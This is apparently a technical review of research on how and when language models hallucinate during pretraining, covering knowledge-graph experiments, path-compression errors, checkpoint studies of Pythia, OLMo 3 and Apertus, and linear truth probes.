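Another explanation is that next-word prediction causes these errors. After writing "Adam Kalai was born on", a model is committed to giving a date, even if it hasn't learned the right one. OpenAI argues that this is not the root of the problem, because any distribution over whole statements can also be generated one word at a time. The theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the model produces words. Committing to a bad opening could still add errors beyond the minimum.

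The proof's simplifications matter more for applying it to real systems. It treats each response as either valid or wrong, so one false date in a long biography counts the same as ten. It also ignores missing context, as when someone asks about "phones" but means landlines. The singleton result concerns arbitrary facts, but many real facts can be partly predicted from others.

### Seen and unseen facts in a knowledge graph

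In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) measured errors on seen and unseen facts separately. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The researchers turned triplets into short strings and trained transformers on them from scratch. The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The smaller dataset had about 6.5 million triplets and the larger about 65 million, and each triplet appeared once per epoch, or pass over the data. Some subjects were entirely absent from training.

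In the test, a model received a subject and a relation and had to supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the graph did not list it for that subject and relation. The models could not abstain, so the rates below are shares of all answers.

Hallucinations about facts in the training data became rarer with longer training and larger models. A model of a given size needed at least 20 epochs to get close to its lowest hallucination rate, while developers usually train language models for only one or a few. The largest model, after the longest training on the smaller dataset, still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities (temperature 1). The rate fell to about 1.5% when it always picked the most likely token (temperature 0).

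No model ever hallucinated less than 50% of the time on unseen facts. After many epochs, this rate tended to rise again, especially at temperature 0. Longer training improved recall of the training data but eventually made guesses about new subjects worse.

These results help distinguish rare facts from absent ones, which are easy to confuse in the singleton argument. Every triplet appeared only once in the corpus, yet enough repetition and a large enough model brought recall to 95% or more, so rarity in the corpus did not always prevent recall. Repetition could not teach the models facts that were absent from the corpus. They still got some of these right, presumably because certain relations have a few common values, which made these facts less arbitrary than birthdays.

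More data also raised the hallucination rate when model size and the number of epochs stayed the same, because every additional triplet was another fact to memorise. This result may not transfer to ordinary text, which repeats facts and has patterns that carry over from one sentence to another. With the triplets, a hallucination rate of 5% or less on seen facts required a model about ten times larger than the standard rule for efficient use of computing power recommends.

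Many subjects have several correct objects for one relation. For example, a paper can have several authors. At temperature 0, a model makes fewer false claims but also names fewer of the correct objects.

Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to flag the remaining hallucinations. Some detectors were probes on the model's activations, and others were full copies of the model with all their weights retrained. The detectors were generally more accurate on larger models, but accuracy is misleading when hallucinations are rare. If only 5% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore looked at precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations, and recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Detectors had the worst combined score on the largest and longest-trained models, so the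 researchers concluded that stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

Part of this decline may have a simple statistical cause. Precision depends on the hallucination rate, although Hron and colleagues treat the combined score as independent of it. A hypothetical detector might flag 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 5% of correct answers. If half of all answers are hallucinations, 94% of its flags are right. If 5% are hallucinations, only 46% are right, even though the detector is no worse at telling hallucinations from correct answers. A user of a stronger model would still face more false alarms for each error found, but the decline does not establish that the remaining errors look more like correct answers.

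### Path reuse and path compression

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, object that analyses such as OpenAI's relate hallucinations to training data and outputs without explaining what happens inside a transformer or when the errors emerge. This is a fair description of OpenAI's theorem, which applies to any model and so cannot predict a sequence of stages in a transformer's training. The objection does not affect the proof, and OpenAI acknowledges that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

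Dai and colleagues study answers that chain several facts. They represent people as nodes in a graph and relations as one-way links, then ask a transformer for a path from one person to another. A graph of three people, John, Kim and Scott, is enough to show the two kinds of error they describe.

In path reuse, the model answers from memory instead of using the prompt. Suppose the full graph has links from John to Kim, from Kim to Scott and directly from John to Scott. A prompt lists only the first two and asks for a path from John to Scott using those links. The correct answer is "John, Kim, Scott". A model that answers "John, Scott" has used the direct link, which is in the graph but not in the prompt.

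In path compression, the model produces a link that isn't in the graph. This time the graph links only John to Kim and Kim to Scott, and the prompt gives no list. The training paths run from John through Kim to Scott, so John and Scott often appear close together. The model skips Kim and answers "John, Scott".

Path reuse appeared early in training. In an experiment on a ten-node graph, the model first learned which links existed in the full graph. With 20% of the available training examples, it later learned to use only the links in the prompt, but with 0.1%, path reuse persisted. Accuracy on prompts then stopped improving even though the training and validation losses continued to fall.

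Path compression developed later. Dai and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 90% of the shortest paths in graphs of 1,000 nodes. The nodes were grouped into communities, with many links within each community and fewer between communities. An answer counted as correct only if every link in it existed.

| Communities | Chance of a link within / between communities | Accuracy after 1 epoch | After 7 epochs | After 49 epochs |
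|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

Accuracy barely fell in the graph with ten communities but dropped by more than ten percentage points in the graphs with 100. In the graph whose errors the researchers examined in detail, the most common error was a jump to a node three links away, and its share of all errors grew with training. These jumps tended to skip the nodes that connect communities and land on nodes with many outgoing links. The decline in accuracy occurred in transformers modelled on Llama 2, Qwen2 and Mixtral, and adding layers did not prevent it.

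Dai and colleagues explain compression by assuming that the model blends one-step and two-step connections. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the weights it gives to each. In the John, Kim and Scott example, every person has at most one outgoing link, so the model's scores after "John" are

score for Kim = λ₁

score for Scott = λ₂

The model skips Kim when λ₂ is greater than λ₁. In a larger graph, the condition for a skip is

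λ₂ / λ₁ > 1 / Σ (1 / outdeg(m))

where the sum runs over every node m that lies between the start and the skipped-to node, and outdeg(m) is the number of links leaving m. If three people connect John to Scott and each has two outgoing links, the sum is 1.5, and a λ₂ two-thirds as large as λ₁ is already enough. Many routes to the same person therefore make a false shortcut more likely. The formula gives a condition for the error but does not explain why λ₂ should grow relative to λ₁ as training continues.

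To test whether compression also occurs in natural language, Dai and colleagues had a Gemini model write 80-word stories about paths in a graph of 500 invented people with 40 types of relation. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the stories, gave them a person's name and checked which people appeared in the continuation, and in what order. The ratio of the generated path's length to the true path's length peaked early, when the training and validation losses were already fairly low, then settled at a lower level. A four-layer model trained on real documents from the DocRED dataset showed a similar pattern, generating more complete paths before it began to overfit.

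The story measure is weaker evidence of hallucination than the graph accuracy, because a story can leave out Kim and still contain nothing false about John and Scott. The graph results include false links, but they come from small models trained on the same paths up to 49 times. They show that a transformer can lose accuracy on connections it had already learned, even when those connections appear correctly and often in its training data. The results leave open whether this happens in large models that see most of their text only once.

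## Hallucination measured across the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Few large models have enough public checkpoints for outsiders to follow them through training. Two exceptions are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, and each has 154 public checkpoints. In some studies of these checkpoints, hallucination scores get steadily worse with training, while in others they fluctuate.

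### Three earlier studies

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested whether a model can get worse at a task while it improves overall. They evaluated eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. Their 12 tasks included two versions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For a question about what to take for a viral infection, the true answer is rest and fluids, and a false one is a full course of antibiotics. In the version called MC2, a model gets a question right if it assigns the true answers a higher total probability than the false ones.

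MC2 scores fell during training, fastest in the largest models. Four other tasks showed a similar pattern. One of them tests whether a model instructed to end a famous quotation with a different word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", still prefers the original "fonder".

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the fall in TruthfulQA scores. As a rough indication of chance variation, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports scores of 34.7, 35.2 and 35.5 for three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that shared the first 90% of training but used different text for the last 10%. In Michaelov and Bergen's regression on their 64 MC2 scores, the estimated effect of training tokens was about 24 times its standard error. That ratio overstates the certainty because checkpoints from the same run are not independent, but chance would rarely produce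 a decline that is also steeper in larger models.

A bigger limitation is that Michaelov and Bergen picked tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so their results don't show how common such declines are. A score can also fall without the model losing a fact. An early checkpoint may score higher because it hasn't yet learned that people often take antibiotics for viral infections.

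*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when they run out of facts. It uses 95 questions, each asking for 25 entries from a well-known list that has at most 15. One prompt begins "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". One response lists the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which count as hallucinations. The other 12 entries are repetitions.

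After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints repeated less and gave more correct answers, but also more hallucinations. Pythia-12B and the OLMo models changed similarly. The trend is unlikely to be noise, because it appeared in several models and the researchers always took the most likely next token, so each checkpoint gives the same output every time.

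The trend's implications for reliability are less clear. A model that fills all 25 places in the planet list has to repeat or invent 17 of them, so fewer repetitions tend to mean more inventions. Ivgi and colleagues therefore removed the number 25 from the prompts. Without it, repetitions fell from 16.4 per question in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. This suggests that the forced length is not the only cause, although the check compared model sizes rather than checkpoints.

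*Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) reported that the scores of Pythia models oscillated up to the final checkpoint instead of following a steady trend. The researchers wanted to confirm an observation from *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), which had plotted the hallucination rate of the 7-billion-parameter model Baichuan 2 against its pretraining tokens. They tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. One measure, SelfCheckGPT, checks whether a model contradicts itself when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Others compare answers with a reference or score summaries of news articles. Model size made almost no difference to self-contradiction. On question answering, the best exact-match scores came from checkpoints before the final one.

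Noise could explain much of these oscillations. SelfCheckGPT depends on randomly sampled answers, so its score can change even if the weights do not. The study gives standard deviations but does not compare the variation between checkpoints with the variation from testing one checkpoint repeatedly. SelfCheckGPT also measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same false answer every time gets a good score.

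Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also proposed a training method, Sensitivity Dropout, that switches off the parts of the model's internal representation that vary most between checkpoints. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on Wikipedia text, its factual precision score was 0.44 with this method and 0.39 with normal training, but its question-answering scores were the same. When they used medical text, the model scored 0.42 on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 0.64 after normal training, so steadier training did not always preserve knowledge.

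### How much scores vary by chance

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, developed a way to measure the normal movement of a benchmark score. They take the last n checkpoints of a run, during which a model improves little, and calculate

noise = standard deviation of the n scores / mean of the n scores

Across benchmarks, this number closely tracked how much scores varied when the researchers retrained a model with different starting weights or a different data order. For one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the ARC Challenge science questions varied within a 1.7-percentage-point range over the last 30 checkpoints. A change of one or two points between neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be random variation.

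The original Pythia suite has only one training run per model size, so a trend could be peculiar to that run. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data orders. Accuracy mostly followed the same course in every run of a given size. Only two runs stood out, both of the 410-million-parameter model and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

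In these reruns, scores on some ordinary tests also fell late in training, especially for the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link this decline to earlier research suggesting that a small model's internal vectors have too few dimensions for its vocabulary. That limitation is unlikely to explain the TruthfulQA result, where the largest models' scores fell fastest.

### Six tests of pattern-following

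The largest swings appear in a study of newer models, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It tested OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. OLMo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints and Apertus has more than 40. The study's six tests show whether a checkpoint solves the task in a prompt or follows a shallow pattern that leads to a different answer.

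| Test | What the prompt provides | Question | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth or plausibility | Obviously true and false claims, correctly labelled | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | False | True |
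| Intuition | No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | A further fact about that person | None defined | The fact |

Except in the persona test, Wen and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to predefined answers, so a checkpoint can't fail because it rambles or uses the wrong format. They average each result over four random selections of prompt examples.

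The best-documented swing is in the successive-answer test. The prompt contains 32 solved problems whose correct answers are 1 through 32, in order. The next problem might be 68 − 62. A model that continues the count answers 33, and one that subtracts answers 6. OLMo 3 32B got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each step between these checkpoints added less than 1% to the text the model had trained on.

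Test noise can't account for this. The test has 494 problems, so the standard error of a score of 81% is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 494) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A score of 0% is also much worse than guessing between the two answers, which would give about 50%. The checkpoint at 2.19 trillion tokens must have preferred the wrong answer on every problem, with all four selections of examples.

Wen and colleagues call such changes mode-hopping, and found them in all six tests. Model size affected where they appeared. On letter-counting problems with repeated answers, OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% accuracy throughout training, while the 32B model often solved the problems but sometimes followed the pattern instead. In the bat-and-ball test, the 7B model nearly always gave the intuitive answer, and the 32B model began to switch between the two answers only after a lot of training. Larger models gave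 the intended answer more often when trained on the same number of tokens, but not when trained with the same amount of computation, because a larger model needs more computation to process each token.

### What sounds true and what is true

The truth test is the one most directly related to hallucination. The examples in the prompt are easy to classify, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is labelled false. They fit two rules, since the claims could be labelled by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The two rules give different answers on the test claims. The claim about Mercury in the table and the claim that silver conducts electricity better than copper both sound false but are true. "Frogs are reptiles" is a misconception, and correct claims in the prompt, such as "Crocodiles are reptiles", make it sound more plausible.

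During the training of OLMo 3 and Apertus, accuracy rose and fell repeatedly on both a set of 287 surprising truths and a set of 277 misconceptions, so longer training did not steadily improve the models' ability to separate true claims from plausible false ones.

A changing preference for answering "True" or "False" could produce similar curves. Every claim in the first set is true, so a checkpoint that always answers "True" gets 100%, and one that always answers "False" gets 0%. These scores are reversed in the second set. Ettinger and colleagues had already run into this problem when developing OLMo 3, and dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ from their evaluations because models usually switched between predicting the more common and the less common answer.

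Comparing scores on the two sets at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations. A growing preference for "True" would raise the score on surprising truths and lower it on misconceptions, whereas a better grasp of the truth would raise both. The arithmetic swing does not have this ambiguity, because the correct answer varies between problems.

### What the controls rule out

To check whether all scores fluctuate, Wen and colleagues first tested the same models on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge, comparing answer probabilities in the same way. Accuracy on these datasets stayed smooth. With the correct labels, for example, the models classified the sentiment and topic datasets with 80% to 100% accuracy throughout training. The swings therefore depend on the misleading prompts and would not be visible to a developer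 who followed only ordinary benchmarks.

A second possibility is that accuracy exaggerates a small change, an objection that other researchers have raised against reports of sudden gains in ability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49 on every problem. If these numbers trade places, accuracy drops from 100% to 0% although the model has hardly changed. The researchers therefore also plotted a soft score,

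P(correct answer) − P(wrong answer)

which would move only from 0.02 to −0.02 in this example. The soft score swung as well, so many of the changes in probability were large.

Networks often train with steps so large that the loss bounces up and down, and the third control checks whether the test scores bounce with it. Wen and colleagues loaded checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B along with the saved state of the optimiser, the program that updates the weights, and trained each for one more step on random pretraining text. The answer probabilities barely changed, even with a very large step. This rules out a score that flips from one step to the next, but many small changes could still accumulate over the 20 billion tokens between two checkpoints.

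They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. If the weights were jittering around one good solution, the average should lie close to it and perform steadily. Averaging reduced the swings in the successive-answer test but did not remove them.

A change in the kind of training data is unlikely to have caused the swings, because the researchers used only checkpoints from the general pretraining stage, in which the text is randomly shuffled. Undertraining is also an unlikely cause, because the models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the standard rule for efficient use of computing power recommends.

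Each model comes from a single training run, however, so the four random selections of examples don't show how results would vary between runs. Nobody has trained OLMo 3 32B a second time to see whether it fails at the same points. Apertus also swings, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to one run, but a different data order might move the failures to other points.

### The capacity explanation

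Wen and colleagues explain mode-hopping as a competition between two kinds of circuits for the model's limited capacity. Early in training, the model learns shallow circuits, such as attention heads that copy an earlier answer or continue a sequence. Later it also learns circuits that infer the task. They think the text in each stretch of training affects which kind prevails. They borrow the idea of competing for capacity from Gu and colleagues' research on data mixing.

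Some of the evidence fits. Larger models, which have more capacity, escape the shallow patterns more often. In a small experiment, the researchers also trained one OLMo 3 32B checkpoint further on three selections of its pretraining data: a random selection, one from stretches of the original run that had pushed the model toward continuing the count, and one from stretches that had pushed it toward subtracting. The model kept switching with the random data, but the other two selections held it to the expected behaviour. The choice of data can therefore control this behaviour, at least for the one test and checkpoint in the experiment.

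The competition between circuits is a conjecture. Wen and colleagues measured answers and did not locate the two circuits, switch either off or measure how much capacity each used. In the first version, from May 2026, they described the two behaviours as distinct algorithms in distinct circuits and wrote that the data "decides which circuits win". They softened this to "may decide" in the abstract of the September version.

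Random shuffling makes it harder to explain how the data could cause these changes. Any two stretches of 20 billion tokens contain nearly the same mixture of text, yet one would have to disable subtraction in this test and the next restore it. That seems possible only if the two behaviours are so evenly balanced that small differences in the text can change which one the model shows.

The long prompts could amplify such small differences. Suppose each example shifts the model's log-odds of subtracting rather than counting by 0.1. After 32 examples the total is 3.2, which gives a 96% probability of subtracting. If further training changes the shift to −0.1, the probability falls to 4%. A slight change in the weights could then cause a large swing in the soft score. Testing the same checkpoints with fewer examples would show whether this happens. Amplification can't be the whole explanation,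 because scores also swing on the bat-and-ball test, which has no examples.

How a checkpoint generalises on one test is usually a poor guide to how it will generalise on another, so the results do not support using "mode" to mean that a whole checkpoint is good or bad at generalising. The correlation between checkpoints' scores on the flipped versions of SST-2 and IMDB was only 0.43, although both datasets are collections of film reviews. Between flipped sentiment and flipped topic labels, it was below 0.1. It was high only between paraphrases of the same dataset, which contain nearly the same misleading cues. Larger models had higher correlations.

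### Misleading prompts and everyday errors

A model can give a wrong answer in these tests even when it has the relevant knowledge. OLMo 3 32B almost certainly did not forget how to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens and relearn it by 2.21 trillion, since its scores on ordinary word problems stayed smooth. The prompt allowed two readings, and the model followed the wrong one. The study does not show that a model's hallucination rate on ordinary questions can jump by 80 points between checkpoints. Few people ask a factual question after 32 examples that suggest a different rule, and the smooth scores on general knowledge are evidence against similar swings in everyday accuracy.

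Ordinary questions can create a weaker version of the same conflict when a false answer is more familiar than the true one. TruthfulQA collects such questions, and Michaelov and Bergen's results suggest that training can strengthen a model's preference for the familiar answer. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues that common knowledge also interferes with learning rare facts, so that a false statement about a rare subject can become more probable than the true one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a related reasoning error, in which models judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise by whether they saw the conclusion in training. If a model assigns nearly equal probability to the true and familiar answers, a little more training could change which one it gives. Wen and colleagues did not test this on everyday questions, but their results make it plausible.

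The persona test comes closest to ordinary recall. In one version, the prompt lists facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him, such as that his dog was called Blondi. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo 3 32B identified him about 90% of the time. When asked for a further fact, such as the name of his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The model could apparently recognise the person and still fail to retrieve facts about him. However, each persona has only five test questions. Sampling 200 answers to each makes the score on those five precise, but a change on one question can move the total by 20 points. Asking the same checkpoints to name Adolf Hitler's doctor, without the description, would show whether the model had lost the fact or had failed to connect it to the description.

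Some evidence suggests that the tests predict behaviour outside the suite. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens with high scores across the suite and one from 4.9 trillion with low scores. After further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attempts to elicit harmful answers by writing the first words of the response for it, and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than those from the end of pretraining. These tests measure reasoning and safety, and the study did not compare how often the two checkpoints state false facts.

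A smooth average can also hide changes in individual answers. If a later checkpoint correctly answers 100 questions it used to get wrong, but misses 100 it used to get right, its score stays the same. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Between two Pythia runs that differed only in their starting weights and data order, kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. On questions with four equally common answers, that means the two models chose the same answer about 62% of the time, although their accuracy was similar. Within a run, agreement with the final checkpoint's answers kept rising until the end of training.

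Models also gain and lose individual facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues saw this with real facts from Wikipedia, and the Allen Institute (Ai2) reports the same for new facts that researchers inserted when they resumed OLMo's training. The same question can therefore get a true answer from one checkpoint and a false one from the next, even when both have the same benchmark score.

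## When a transformer begins to separate true from false statements

Researchers can also look for factual grounding inside the network by training a linear probe to tell a checkpoint's activations on true statements from those on false ones. This works well in many language models because a flat boundary in activation space separates most true statements from most false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied why and when training produces this separation. In their small models, the separation appears well after the model has memorised the facts.

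In these experiments, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data.

### Why tracking truth could help prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can predict the second one better, which lowers its loss.

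They looked for such clustering in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels whether the events mentioned in a text happened. Of 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

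This evidence is indirect. The annotators judged events from the text alone, so "certain-false" marks an event that the text reports as not having happened. If an article reports that a driver "was unable to stop", the stopping is certain-false, but the sentence may be accurate. The texts are Wikipedia articles, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which first collected them, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. The figures therefore show that events that did not happen cluster within articles, but not that authors' false claims cluster across the web.

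### A four-token task

In natural text, whether a statement is true correlates with its style and topic, so Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial data in which a false statement can be recognised only by comparing it with the facts. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the full list of attributes, so a wrong first attribute means the second is random too.

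Suppose a model has memorised every fact. If it ignores the warning, it has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. If it uses the warning, it can be certain after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. With a long list of attributes, the average reduction in loss approaches the binary entropy of ρ,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

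This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

When 99% of examples are true, about four-fifths of the benefit of using the warning comes from the 1% that are false. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores the warning gives each wrong attribute a probability of 0.01/512, for a loss of 15.6 bits when one appears. A model that uses the warning gives it a probability of 1/512, for a loss of 9 bits. Using the warning therefore lowers the loss by 6.6 bits on each false example but only 0.014 bits on each true one.

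### How a mismatch becomes a signal

The simplest model in the study has one attention layer, which always averages over the tokens so far. A normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length. Training changes only the matrix that determines what each token contributes to the average.

After training, "France" adds the output direction for "Paris" and subtracts its own input direction. "Paris" adds the input direction for "France" and subtracts its own output direction, so the contributions cancel when the two tokens appear together. If "Rome" follows "France" instead, the sum contains "Paris" minus "Rome" and "Italy" minus "France", which do not cancel.

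For a subject x with stored attribute g(x), followed by an observed attribute y, the combined contribution is

ζ = −α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

Here e(·) and u(·) are input and output directions, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four weights are positive. The squared length of ζ is larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ when y is wrong.

Normalisation lets a linear probe detect this difference in length, because it rescales components of the vector that are otherwise the same in every example, such as one that marks the token's position. If all four weights equal 1, the vector at the first attribute has a length of √2 after a match and √3 after a mismatch. Dividing a fixed component of 1 by these lengths gives 0.71 after a match and 0.58 after a mismatch, so a probe can separate the two cases with a threshold between these values.

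Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true from false statements at this token. The subject and the attribute each add their own vector, so the representations of France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those of France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe therefore cannot score both true pairs high and both false pairs low.

The same division changes the model's confidence about the second attribute. After a true pair, the vector is shorter, so dividing by its length produces larger scores and a higher probability for "British". After a false pair, the scores are smaller, and the leftover "Paris" direction competes with "British", with the two tying in the idealised model.

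### Facts first, the truth signal later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model, including its attention and token vectors, on 512 subjects with 99% true examples. Within the first 1,000 batches, it predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true examples. It was just as confident in the stored attribute after a false pair, even though the next attribute was random.

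The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the stored attribute after a false pair. As the theory predicts, a probe could separate true from false examples after the normalisation step but not before it.

A model has to store a fact before it can detect a mismatch, which explains why it learns facts before it separates true statements from false ones. The small reward for detecting mismatches may help explain why the signal takes so long to appear. Raising the share of true examples delayed the signal further, although it still appeared at 99.9%, where the binary entropy is only 0.011 bits. It did not appear when there were no false examples. The simplest model does develop the signal without false examples, because its fixed attention makes it combine the first pair with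 the second subject, whereas a model with trainable attention can learn to ignore the first pair.

The delay resembles grokking, except that the truth signal improves predictions on the training examples themselves.

### Natural language and real checkpoints

The next experiment used CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, such as where a person works or which language they speak. The researchers made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Small transformers with feed-forward layers again memorised the facts quickly and developed the truth signal later. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true from false sentences almost perfectly. Each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment does not test whether a single signal covers many kinds. The researchers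 also created the clustering themselves by pairing the sentences this way, so the result shows that clustering can produce the signal, but not that it does so in ordinary pretraining.

They looked for signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the same result would also come from a general tendency to continue the pattern in a prompt, as in Wen and colleagues' tests.

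A probe separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all of Llama's middle and late layers. The researchers then steered the model by shifting its activations in the direction from the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences, so the direction affects what the model predicts.

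An appendix reports the signal across checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contains four statements, and the first three are either all true or all false. The probe's score at distinguishing these two cases is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives how much higher the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's prediction is after false statements than after true ones.

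| Training step | Correct token ranked first | Probe AUC | Added entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Recall rises faster at first, but the probe improves alongside it, and there is no late jump. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases are less distinct because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy mechanism is one way for a truth signal to arise, but it may arise differently in large models. Small differences in the table mean little, since the probe scored well below 0.5 on an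 untrained network and dipped to 0.78 at step 130,000 before recovering.

### What a truth probe detects

If "true" means frequent, a widely repeated falsehood should fall on the true side of the boundary. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a related question by training transformers on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability assigned to the candidate solutions, compared with the 50% expected from matching the training frequencies. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 44% to 49% at every model size, so the models did not prefer the truth. A different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication, left the correct solution with 56%, so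 consistency is not the only factor.

Probes can also pick up features of wording. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes labeled nearly all of the first kind correctly and nearly all of the second kind incorrectly. They classified both kinds well only from the middle layers onward. Truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes also get worse when statements are superficially reworded, even on questions the model answers correctly. A rising probe score across checkpoints is therefore stronger evidence of a truth signal if the rise appears across several layers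 and wordings.

### Do confidence estimates keep up with knowledge?

A probe or other confidence estimator trained on one checkpoint may become outdated as the model learns and forgets facts. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues tested this on the open models Olmo 3 and Marin in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026). For Olmo 3, they trained estimators on checkpoints from the first 30% of pretraining and tested them on checkpoints from 40% onward.

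Testing on all questions can be misleading because some questions are hard for every checkpoint. An estimator that has learned only which questions are hard will score well without detecting any change in the model. The researchers therefore also used contrast sets, which contain only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. The table gives AUC scores for Olmo 3 32B on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

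| Source of the confidence estimate | All questions | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier checkpoint | 0.846 | 0.500 |
| Always higher for later checkpoints | 0.548 | 0.712 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 0.903 | 0.808 |
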